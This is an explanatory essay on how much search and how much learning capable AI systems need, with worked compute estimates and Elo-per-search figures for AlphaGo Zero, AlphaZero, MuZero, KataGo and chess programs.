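# Search and learning: how much of each a capable AI system needs

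## What is meant by search and by learning?

Search and learning are the two main ways AI systems use computation to perform better. Learning means spending computation to change the system's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to an input, so that later problems benefit too. Search means spending computation on one problem by generating candidate moves, plans or answers and evaluating them before choosing. A chess program is learning when it plays a million practice games and adjusts its parameters as it goes, and searching when it looks through ten thousand continuations of the position on the board.

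Training compute is all the computation that goes into producing the finished system. Inference compute is all the computation the finished system uses when it runs, including any search. The developer trains the system once, in advance, but the finished system has to search again for each problem. Some programs, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, also search during training to make examples to learn from. That search counts as training compute because its results are used to set the system's parameters.

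### Recognising a move and calculating one

A human chess player uses both learning and search. In many positions a strong player sees a good move at once, having developed a feel over thousands of games for which moves suit which patterns of pieces. In other positions the player has to calculate, for example that if the bishop takes the knight, the pawn recaptures, and then the queen has a check. The player follows a few such lines, compares where they end and picks one. Recognition draws on work done years ago and takes almost no time during the game. Calculation takes minutes, and most of it is useless two moves later because the position has changed.

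Psychologists disagree about how much a chess grandmaster's skill depends on search and how much on learning. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, compared a top grandmaster's tournament results with results from simultaneous matches against about half a dozen other grandmasters, where there is little time to look ahead. The player's rated skill was only slightly lower in the simultaneous games, and Gobet and Simon took this as evidence that recognition matters more than calculation. Other psychologists have studied the errors grandmasters make in fast and slow games and drawn the opposite conclusion. In any case, the comparison concerns a player with a lifetime of training who loses some thinking time, whereas a beginner who cannot calculate has very little else to rely on.

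Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, has a textbook version of the same split. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, separate "background planning", which gradually improves a stored policy for many situations, from "decision-time planning", which starts when the program meets a situation and ends when it picks an action. Programs typically discard the results of decision-time planning, which often matters little because the same situation is unlikely to come up again soon in a large problem. Sutton and Barto add that people do not ordinarily call decision-time planning methods learning if they keep no long-term memory.

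Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, built the split between learning and search into a program for Go on a small 9×9 board. The program had two sets of parameters. It learned the permanent set from 100,000 games against itself. It learned the transient set during play, by simulating games from the current position, and cleared it at the start of each game. It used both sets to weight the same features, patterns of stones no larger than 3×3, and updated both with the same rule. With only the permanent set, the program won 5% of its games against GnuGo, a standard benchmark opponent. With only the transient set, it did slightly better against GnuGo than UCT, the leading search method of the time, and with both sets it did much better than UCT.

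The 5% figure does not show how well learning can do in Go, because 3×3 patterns describe a board crudely. The experiment is useful because it shows how similar the two halves of the program are. They use the same features and update rule, but differ in which positions they cover and how long their results are kept. An observer therefore cannot tell from the algorithm alone whether a program is searching or learning.

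*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the two approaches direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out an answer afresh for each problem. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from problems to answers, which spreads the computation over every later use. According to the essay, as compute grows without limit, a direct optimiser finds the best answer, while an amortised one converges on the best guess that its training data supports, which may be some way off. By the same reasoning, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a very large amount of compute, while one that purely amortises has to see millions of games. Most systems that use direct optimisation mix the two, starting the search from a learned guess.

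### Why the word "search" needs care

Learning can also be described as search. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the network's errors, makes that change, and repeats. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes learning algorithms as searching through possible parameters, just as planning algorithms search through possible plans. It treats evolution similarly, as a process that selects organisms for genetic fitness, which could also be called a search over genomes. Mitchell's older textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, presents learning a concept as searching a space of hypotheses for the one that best fits the examples. If all of this counts as search, it no longer makes sense to ask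 how much search and how much learning a system needs.

A narrower definition of search does little to separate it from learning. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one, and the more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. A critic in the discussion below the essay wants the word to cover any general method that takes in an objective and returns something that scores well on it. The essay and the critic disagree about whether human problem-solvers do much searching, among other things, but both count gradient descent as a central example of search.

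Here, search means work done on a single problem. Gradient descent over millions of training examples counts as learning, no matter how many parameter settings it passes through. Adjusting the transient parameters in the 9×9 Go program counts as search, even though it uses a learning rule, because the program discards those parameters after one game.

A search process is also distinct from its product. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which a designer found by searching through possible tools for one that holds water in a bottle, but which does no searching itself. The chess player's instant recognition may likewise be the product of a long selection process but involve little selection when the player uses it. This is less clear for a trained network, which could in principle learn to run its own search within a single evaluation.

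### Sutton's claim, and what it leaves open

The best-known statement about search and learning is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, who also co-wrote the textbook and the 9×9 Go paper. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says building in knowledge helps in the short term, then stops helping and starts to get in the way. He names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with more computation.

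Sutton favors both search and learning over hand-built expertise, so he has no need to say how much of each a system should have, and he doesn't. His examples wouldn't settle the question either, because they combine the two in such different proportions. The chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, and Sutton remarks that learning did not play a big role in it. Speech recognition moved to statistical methods and then to deep learning, and his account of it includes almost no search. Computer Go needed both. A reader could accept the whole essay and still not know whether a given system would gain more from ten times the training or ten times the search.

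### Units for compute and for strength

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. If a network has ten million parameters and uses each in one multiplication and one addition, evaluating one position takes about 2 × 10^7 FLOP. If the program evaluates a thousand positions before it moves, the move takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP. The search budget is the number of positions or candidates evaluated per decision, or the compute used to evaluate them. Here it is a thousand times the compute of a single evaluation, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger.

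For playing strength the usual scale is the Elo rating. Only differences on it mean anything. If player A has a rating D points above player B, the formula predicts that A will score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. Take a lead of 200 points. Then 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so A should win roughly three games in four. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, equate a gap of 230 points with a 79% chance of winning, and the formula gives the same number.

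The Elo scale is logarithmic in the odds. Every 400 points multiply A's odds by ten, so a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. Orders of magnitude also measure compute on a logarithmic scale, so a natural question is how many Elo points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

### Why neither extreme works

A program without learning could try to search every possible game. If each position offers b legal moves and a game lasts d moves, counting each side's turn as one, there are about b^d possible games. AlphaGo's developers put b at roughly 35 and d at roughly 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go, which gives about 10^123 games of chess and 10^360 games of Go.

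Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, had already made this calculation with slightly different numbers. He assumed 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives about a thousand possibilities for a White move and Black's reply. Assuming 40 such pairs in a game, he got 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years for its first move, but his own figures give about 10^106 years.

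Faster hardware helps very little. A machine that had checked a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35 by now, enough to search 23 moves ahead in chess and not quite 15 in Go. A machine ten times as fast would search less than half a move further in Go.

The opposite extreme is a program that never calculates because it has memorised the answers. Shannon considered this too, as a "dictionary" listing every possible chess position with the correct move beside it. He put the number of positions at roughly 10^43 and dismissed the design as equally impractical. A table for Go would be even larger, because each of the 361 points on the full board is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3^361 arrangements, about 10^172. Even with unlimited storage, somebody would have to fill the table in, and Shannon could suggest only the exhaustive calculation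 he had just ruled out or a chess master. A smaller table is easy to build, but it provides no move when the exact position is missing, which is most of the time in a game with this many positions.

Learning is useful because it lets a system respond sensibly to positions it has never met, which a table cannot do. The chess player hasn't memorised this position either, but has seen enough similar ones to judge it. Such learned judgement makes search practical, and Silver and Huang's team describe two ways it does so. A program can stop partway down a line and estimate who is winning, which cuts the depth of the search. It can also consider only promising moves, which cuts the breadth.

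The reduction in computation can be very large. AlphaGo's value network estimates who is winning. A single evaluation by this network came close to the accuracy of playing out many games from the position with a strong move-picking network, and used 15,000 times less computation. In its match against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo also evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess machine Deep Blue did against Kasparov, though this comparison is loose because the games are different and 18 years of research separate the two matches.

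Search can improve a program's decisions even after it has finished learning. Sutton and Barto describe TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned to judge positions by playing against itself. When it searched further ahead using the same learned judgement, it chose better moves but took longer over each one.

### The forecaster's question

In theory, learning can be thought of as a way to save search. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) study problems that come with a verifier, which is any way to check whether a candidate answer is right, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a piece of code. A program can always solve such problems eventually by listing candidates until one passes, so the value of learning is the time it saves.

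Achille and Soatto start from an older result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff. A single general-purpose solver can handle any task whose solutions can be checked, but it may take up to 2^L times as long as the best specialised program, where L is that program's length in bits. For a program of only 100 bits, the factor is about 10^30. Past experience helps by giving the solver a shorter way to describe the program it needs, and each bit saved halves the factor. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up from training data equals the amount of information that the data and the solution share. Ten bits of relevant knowledge can therefore cut the search by a factor of at most about a thousand.

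This is a kind of exchange rate, but a forecaster cannot use it directly because it is in bits, while training is measured in FLOP. The number of FLOP needed to learn a relevant bit depends on the task, the data and the method, so it has to be measured in experiments on real systems. The theory also assumes a reliable verifier, which many tasks lack.

How much search and learning a system needs matters to anyone trying to predict when AI will reach some level of ability. A user can buy more search the same day, for the one problem that seems worth it. More training requires a new and possibly very expensive run before anybody benefits. If a club player has to beat a grandmaster, thinking longer about each move might close part of the gap, and the rest would take more years of practice. A forecaster has to estimate the same split between search and training for an AI system that falls short.

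## How does AlphaZero combine the two?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are good systems for measuring that split because their search and learning are separate procedures, each with its own compute requirements. DeepMind published both in 2017. AlphaGo Zero came first and plays only Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules and trained it entirely on games against itself, whereas the original AlphaGo had started from human games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

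AlphaZero is a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, training a separate copy for each game. AlphaZero keeps the core of AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, but it predicts the expected result of a game instead of the chance of winning, because chess has draws. It also doesn't rotate and reflect positions as AlphaGo Zero did, because that works in Go but not in chess.

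Each program has one neural network with two outputs. The policy output, p, gives a probability for every move. The value output, v, estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 (the player to move will lose) to +1 (that player will win). The network can play without search by picking the move with the highest probability. The program plays better when it uses the network in a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones more. The name comes from older programs that evaluated a position by playing semi-random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero doesn't play out these games and uses v instead.

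### One simulation

The search is a series of simulations, each of which adds one position to the tree. For every move in the tree, the program keeps three numbers: P, the probability the network assigns to the move; N, the number of simulations that have passed through it; and Q, the average value of the positions those simulations reached.

A simulation starts by selecting. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, does the same in the next position, and continues until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

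U = c_puct × P × √(total visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N)

The constant c_puct scales the bonus. A move to which the network gives a high probability gets a large bonus at first, but the bonus shrinks as the search visits that move more often, so in the long run the choice depends mainly on Q.

Next the program expands the tree by adding the new position, and evaluates it by running the network once. The network returns a value v for the position and a probability P for each move that could follow. If the game is already over, the program uses the game's result instead. Finally, the program backs up the value by retracing its path to the current position, adding one to N for each move along the way and updating each Q to include the new value. It flips the sign of the value at every step because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

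Here is an invented case with three moves, 16 simulations so far and c_puct set to 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The next simulation goes through A. If it finds a strong reply by the opponent, worth −0.50 to the player choosing, A's average drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and its Q + U to about 0.24, so the simulation after that goes through B. If simulations through A keep returning low values, the search will abandon it, even though the network initially rated it twice as likely as B.

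### From visit counts to a training target

When the simulations run out, the program turns the visit counts into move probabilities, π:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the move probabilities π favor the most-visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. If A, B and C end up with 1,200, 320 and 80 visits, π is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, compared with the raw network's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the probability of playing the most-visited move approaches 1. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves, to get a variety of positions, and a temperature near zero after that. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search had some chance of trying any move.

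After each game, the program stores every position together with its π and with z, the result from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ by gradient descent to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the difference between the value output and the game's actual result. If the player went on to win (z = 1) and the value output was 0.2, the penalty is 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. In the example, it is about 0.74 before training and would fall to 0.69 if the two matched exactly. The third term, scaled by a small constant c, penalises large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting.

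### Why the loop works, and when it doesn't

The search usually picks better moves than the raw network that guides it. Training the network to imitate the search transfers some of that advantage to the network's parameters. Guided by the stronger network, the next search finds even better moves, which become the next training targets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in MuZero, a later DeepMind program, where search improves the training targets and training on them improves future searches.

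In his Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Eric Jang, an AI researcher who rebuilt the system in 2026, explains the gain with an example. If 1,000 simulations raise the raw network's win rate, a network that has learned to imitate the results starts at that higher rate without any search. Another 1,000 simulations then raise it further. Training a network to give directly the answers that a slower search produced is called distillation, and the system repeats it many times.

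Jang also compares the loop with a scheme that learns only from wins. Two nearly equal players play 100 games of 300 moves, and the program copies whatever the winner did. If one player wins 51 games to 49 because of a single clever move, that move is one of tens of thousands the program copies, and the rest teach it nothing new. Search suggests an improvement at every position, including positions from lost games, so the program doesn't have to work out afterwards which move made the difference.

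The search can choose worse moves than the raw network if v is wrong, because the errors back up through the tree. Too few simulations can also give a noisy result. Jang describes one way v could become wrong, in which the players resign so early that the training data no longer contains finished positions and the network loses its ability to judge them. The game's result, z, anchors the process because the rules decide who won. Early in training, the network's move probabilities are close to random, and most of the useful learning is about which finished or nearly finished positions are wins. The network then learns to judge earlier positions by building on these.

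As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero tested its network after every 1,000 training steps. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it as the generator of training games only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network, and it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

To test whether human games could have replaced self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. On games between professionals, it predicted the human move 54% of the time, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

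### Two search budgets

AlphaGo Zero searches both during training and when it plays afterwards, and figures for one are easy to mistake for figures for the other. During training, it ran 1,600 simulations per move in games against itself, which took about 0.4 seconds per move. AlphaZero used 800, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). The number of simulations used in training affects how good the training targets are, and changing it afterwards requires training again.

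In play, the user decides how much the system searches before each move. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero five seconds a move in its rating tournament, about twelve times as long as in training, and gave AlphaZero a minute a move in its matches. Both ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The user can also turn search off, which cuts AlphaGo Zero's rating from 5,185 to 3,055.

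### Where the training compute goes

How much of AlphaGo Zero's training compute was search? In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself at 1,600 simulations a move. The published figures do not include the average length of a game. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post that estimates the price of repeating the work, assumes 211 moves. *Zero performance*, a message on a mailing list for Go programmers, assumes around 200, and reads each simulation as one evaluation of the network. With 200 moves, the search comes to

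4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 × 10^12 evaluations,

or 1.6 trillion. The learning consisted of 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions:

700,000 × 2,048 ≈ 1.4 × 10^9 examples,

or 1.4 billion. Learning from an example costs more than evaluating a position, because the program also has to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. The usual rule of thumb is three times as much. On that basis the learning cost as much as 4.3 billion evaluations, and the search cost about 365 times more. More than 99% of the compute that people call AlphaGo Zero's "training" was therefore search.

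The same result holds for a single position. The program used 1,600 evaluations to produce the position's training target, then trained on the position about one and a half times on average, which took as much computation as four or five evaluations.

Any learning system has to get data somehow, but nearly all the computation used to generate these games went into searching at each move. Had the raw network played all 4.9 million games without searching, they would have taken about a billion evaluations, less than a quarter of the computation used to learn from them. Searching gave the network better moves to imitate than it would have chosen on its own. A developer with a big enough collection of expert games could skip this computation, but somebody else would have done the work of finding those moves.

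Several of the inputs are approximate:

- Game length is an assumption. AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games, except in a random 10% that it played out, and it stopped any game at 722 moves. If the average were only 100 moves, search would still be over 99% of the total.
- The program keeps the useful part of its tree from one move to the next. If the 1,600 includes simulations inherited from the previous move, the number of new evaluations is smaller. Simulations that end in a finished game need no evaluation either.
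- The count leaves out the test games between old and new networks. With 700 tests of 400 games each, these add about 6% to the search. They alone cost some twenty times as much as the learning.

The hardware also suggests that playing games took more computation than learning from them. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* calculates that one machine, at 0.4 seconds per move, could have made only 648,000 moves in three days, so DeepMind must have used about 1,595 machines, with 6,380 TPUs in total, to play the games. The learning ran on 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues report that 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated games while 64 second-generation TPUs trained the networks. Chips of different types are not equivalent, so these ratios are only a rough check, but both are large enough that learning is unlikely to have used most of the computation.

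A later 40-day run, which produced the strongest AlphaGo Zero, provides another check. It used 29 million games and a network twice as deep, with about 46 million parameters. The network applies nearly all of them at each of the 361 points on the board, so an evaluation takes about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, search takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is practically all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, since Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, gives the same figure for the total. The total was far above the trend for AI systems of its time.

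### Does search help more in training or in play?

The compute figures show where DeepMind used its compute, but not where search helped most. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by switching parts of the search on and off. They used MuZero, which was introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero, but its search isn't given the rules, so it has to learn to predict the consequences of its moves.

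Hamrick's team trained several versions of the program on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robot control, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. They scored each version on a scale where 0% is the performance of a randomly initialised player and 100% is that of the full program.

| Version | Use of search | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-Step | One step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
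| Learn | Full search for training targets | 68.5% |
| Data | Full search to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search for both, and in play | 100% |

Search during training raised the median by more than 43 points over the minimal version, while search in play added fewer than 10. Search helped training about equally by providing better targets and by steering the program into more useful positions to learn from. Looking just two steps ahead was enough to train a reasonable raw network, even for Go and Sokoban.

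For most of these tasks, a developer could therefore leave search out of the finished system and lose little performance. But the median obscures two exceptions, a control task called Acrobot and 9×9 Go, where search during play was crucial. Go is the most relevant of these tasks to AlphaZero. The experiment also compared versions after a fixed number of learning steps, without counting the compute they used for search during learning, so it doesn't show which use of search gives more improvement per FLOP.

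Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained programs more search in play than they had used in training. On the seven tasks other than Go, 625 simulations a move gave a median score 4.7 points below the usual setting. One likely cause is that errors in MuZero's learned predictions build up as it looks further ahead, a problem AlphaZero avoids because it has the exact rules. However, replacing the learned predictions with a perfect simulator improved the median by only about 2 points.

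The value output was also a weakness. When the researchers replaced the tree search with one that tries every move in turn, performance collapsed, and in Sokoban it fell well below that of the raw network. They attribute this to the value output being unreliable for moves the program rarely makes, which the usual search avoids because it follows the network's probabilities. Similarly, when a maze-game player met unfamiliar mazes, searching with the perfect simulator helped a little, but performance levelled off far below what direct training on those mazes would have achieved, so search could not make up for the missing learning.

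### Making the training cheaper

If search uses nearly all the training compute, a program that learns more from each position will save mostly search, because it needs fewer games. This is largely what happened with KataGo, David Wu's open-source Go program, which learned from self-play in the same way as AlphaZero. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimates that this took 1.4 GPU-years, while ELF took 74, about 50 times as much. AlphaZero's own Go run took about 41 TPU-years.

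One of Wu's changes was to vary the number of simulations from turn to turn. The value output gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output benefits from long searches, because a short search rarely departs far from the network's existing policy. Any fixed number of simulations is a compromise between the two, so KataGo ran a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a fast one on the rest, and trained only on the fully searched turns. For most of the run the two settings were up to 1,000 and 200 simulations, which averages 400 a turn.

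To measure each change, Wu removed them one at a time in two-day runs and calculated how much longer training would take without it.

| Change | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Mixing full and fast searches | 1.37× |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then deleting the wasted visits from the target | 1.25× |
| Letting the network combine information from across the whole board | 1.60× |
| Also predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30× |
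| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimisations | 1.55× |

These factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu suspects the true figure is higher, because several changes were still growing in importance when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in infrastructure. The two changes to the search multiply to only 1.7 and the other four to 5.3, so most of the measured saving came from better learning, although most of the compute saved would have gone to search. Predicting who owns each point, for example, helps the network learn because a player that lost by misjudging one corner gets feedback about that corner as well as the result.

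Jang's rebuild, AutoGo, is an open-source program that plays on 9×9 and full-size boards. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had about $10,000 of donated compute and spent about $4,000 of it on exploration and $3,000 on the final run. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* put the TPU cost of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run at about $3 million at 2018 rental rates. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Jang's strong version learned by playing against KataGo's existing models and so drew on search that KataGo's developers had already paid for. At the time of the interview, he was still checking whether his program could reach that level from scratch.

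Jang's experience suggests which ways of making training more efficient still matter. Faster GPUs had made the choice of network design less important, and a strong starting point made some of KataGo's extra predictions unnecessary. Varying the number of simulations made little difference for him, whereas Wu had measured a 1.37-fold gain from it. Starting on a 9×9 board did help, because small games finish quickly and teach the network to judge endings before it moves to the full board. Jang estimates that AlphaGo Zero spent roughly its first 30 hours catching up with a network trained on human games, and thinks practice on small boards could remove much of that delay.

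He also tried separating the search from the games. His program picked stored positions at random and searched them again with its latest network, instead of searching at each move during a game. This kept the GPU fully busy because no search had to wait for the previous move. It worked as long as the current player might reach those positions. Otherwise, the program used compute to learn good replies to positions it would never reach.

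## How much search does its Go play rely on?

AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 in DeepMind's tournament with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 without search. By the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version that searches. No one has played enough games to observe such odds directly, so the gap depends on results against programs of intermediate strength.

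This gain is easier to compare with those of other systems when expressed as Elo points per tenfold increase in search. Calculating that rate requires the number of simulations run in five seconds, which DeepMind did not publish.

### From five seconds to a rate

In the three-day training run, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 a second. At that speed five seconds is enough for 20,000 simulations. The raw network evaluates one position per move, so the search multiplies the work by roughly 20,000, which is 4.3 orders of magnitude:

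2,130 / log₁₀(20,000) = 2,130 / 4.30 ≈ 495 Elo per tenfold increase.

Doubling the number of simulations adds about 149 points, since a doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude. Even if this rate stayed constant, each extra simulation would add fewer points than the one before, because going from 10 simulations to 20 would add as many points as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

The figure of 20,000 has two problems. The first is that the timing comes from a network with 20 blocks (groups of layers), while the rated network had 40. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 paper on how to defeat KataGo, reports that one evaluation takes 1.68 × 10^10 FLOP for a KataGo network with 20 blocks and 3.34 × 10^10 for one with 40. The larger network should therefore run at about half the speed, which gives 10,000 simulations.

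The other problem is that Silver and colleagues do not say how many TPUs each training game used, though the tournament machine had four. Their AlphaZero preprint offers a clue, because it lists the speed in training and the speed in matches on four TPUs.

| Game | Time for 800 simulations in training | Simulations per second in training | Positions per second in matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
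| Chess | 40 ms | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Shogi | 80 ms | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Go | 200 ms | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The match speed is exactly four times the training speed in all three games, as it would be if each training game ran on one TPU. The length of the games also suggests one TPU per game. AlphaZero's chess training used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours and produced 44 million games. At 40 milliseconds per move, one TPU per game gives 92 moves a game, counting both sides, which is close to the usual 80 or so. Four TPUs per game would give 23, which is far too few.

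AlphaGo Zero trained at the same 4,000 simulations a second, so it probably used one TPU per game too. If so, its self-play would have used about 1,600 TPUs, not the estimated 6,380, which assumed four per machine. The tournament machine would also have been four times as fast as the training timing suggests.

| Adjustment | Simulations in 5 seconds | Elo per tenfold | Elo per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
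| Larger network only | 10,000 | 533 | 160 |
| None | 20,000 | 495 | 149 |
| Larger network and four TPUs | 40,000 | 463 | 139 |
| Four TPUs only | 80,000 | 434 | 131 |

The best guess is 40,000 simulations per move, or about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP. The exact choice matters little because the rate depends on the logarithm of the search budget. The highest budget in the table is eight times the lowest, but the rates differ by less than a quarter. All four rows give roughly 500 Elo per tenfold increase in search, or 150 per doubling.

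AlphaGo Zero reuses part of its tree, so its search for each move also includes simulations from earlier turns. The 40-block version also had a transposition table, which lets the program recognise a position it has already reached by a different order of moves. In KataGo, this kind of reuse typically saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search. If AlphaGo Zero saved as much, the tree behind each move could be up to twice as large as five seconds of new evaluations would build. Doubling 40,000 to 80,000 lowers the rate from 463 to 434, so this correction is also small.

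### What the network achieves by itself

The same tournament shows how strong the raw network is compared with DeepMind's earlier programs, all of which searched.

| Program | Search hardware | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | none | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
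| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

With one evaluation per move, the raw network comes within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, and the formula predicts that it would win about 37% of their games. Two years of improvements in learning had nearly made up for the lack of a search spread over 176 GPUs. Against AlphaGo Lee, the raw network would win only about 2% of games. Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero therefore had the strength of a professional but not of a world champion, and its network had learned from training games that used an enormous amount of search.

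Without search, the network is rated 684 points below AlphaGo Lee. At 463 points per tenfold increase in simulations, it would need about 30 simulations to close that gap. So AlphaGo Zero may rely on search to beat the best humans, but it probably needs only tens of simulations to do it. The other tens of thousands raise its rating to 5,185. This estimate assumes that the first simulations add as many points per doubling as later ones, which we can't confirm from AlphaGo Zero's two ratings.

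### The curve behind the average

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* plots the ratings of several KataGo networks against the number of visits per move (roughly, the number of simulations, including any kept from the previous turn). With visits on a logarithmic scale, the lines are approximately straight, and stronger networks have similar lines higher up. This supports the idea that each doubling of visits adds a roughly constant amount to the rating, although the individual figures are less regular.

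| Network | Change in search per move | Elo gain | Elo per tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | none to 8 | 325 | 360 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 796 |
| KataGo, older network | 1,600 to 80,000 | 834 | 491 |
| AlphaZero, reproduced by DeepMind | 800 to 16,000 | 1,040 | 799 |

The first eight simulations add relatively few points, probably because the most-visited move after eight visits will often still be the network's first choice. The rate of gain more than doubles between 8 and 512 simulations. On this curve, a gain of 684 points takes about 23 simulations, close to the 30 estimated from the average rate, because the slow start and fast middle roughly offset each other.

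The later rows are harder to interpret. The 834 points for the older KataGo network come from extending a straight line to 80,000 visits, and the true curve may bend before then. The AlphaZero figure covers some of the same range and is over 60% higher. This may be because different networks gain different amounts from search, or because the ratings come from different groups of opponents, which can stretch the rating scale differently.

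*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) uses the same rating scale as the 2022 KataGo figures and implies a rating of about 5,124 for that KataGo network at 4,096 visits, up from 4,500 at 512 and 2,738 with no search. KataGo therefore gains almost 2,400 points from about 4,000 visits, more than AlphaGo Zero gained from perhaps ten times as many. The paper also reports that a KataGo-style program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, still gained 111 points when its visits doubled, rising from 3,863 at 32,768 visits to 3,974 at 65,536.

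The amount of search a Go program needs to reach a given rating depends on its network. A KataGo network that the researchers had retrained to resist attacks reached a rating of 3,967 with 64 visits a move. The vision transformer needed 1,024 times as many visits to reach about the same rating.

### The same estimate in chess

Chess programs gain less from search than Go programs do, at least in Elo points. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The players included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, each in three forms: the policy output alone, the value output alone, and the full program with 400 simulations.

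| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Going from the policy alone to 400 simulations increases search by 2.6 orders of magnitude. Over that range, AlphaZero gains 693 points, which is 266 for each tenfold increase in search, or 80 for each doubling. Leela gains 566 points, which is 218 for each tenfold increase, or 65 for each doubling. These rates are around half of AlphaGo Zero's.

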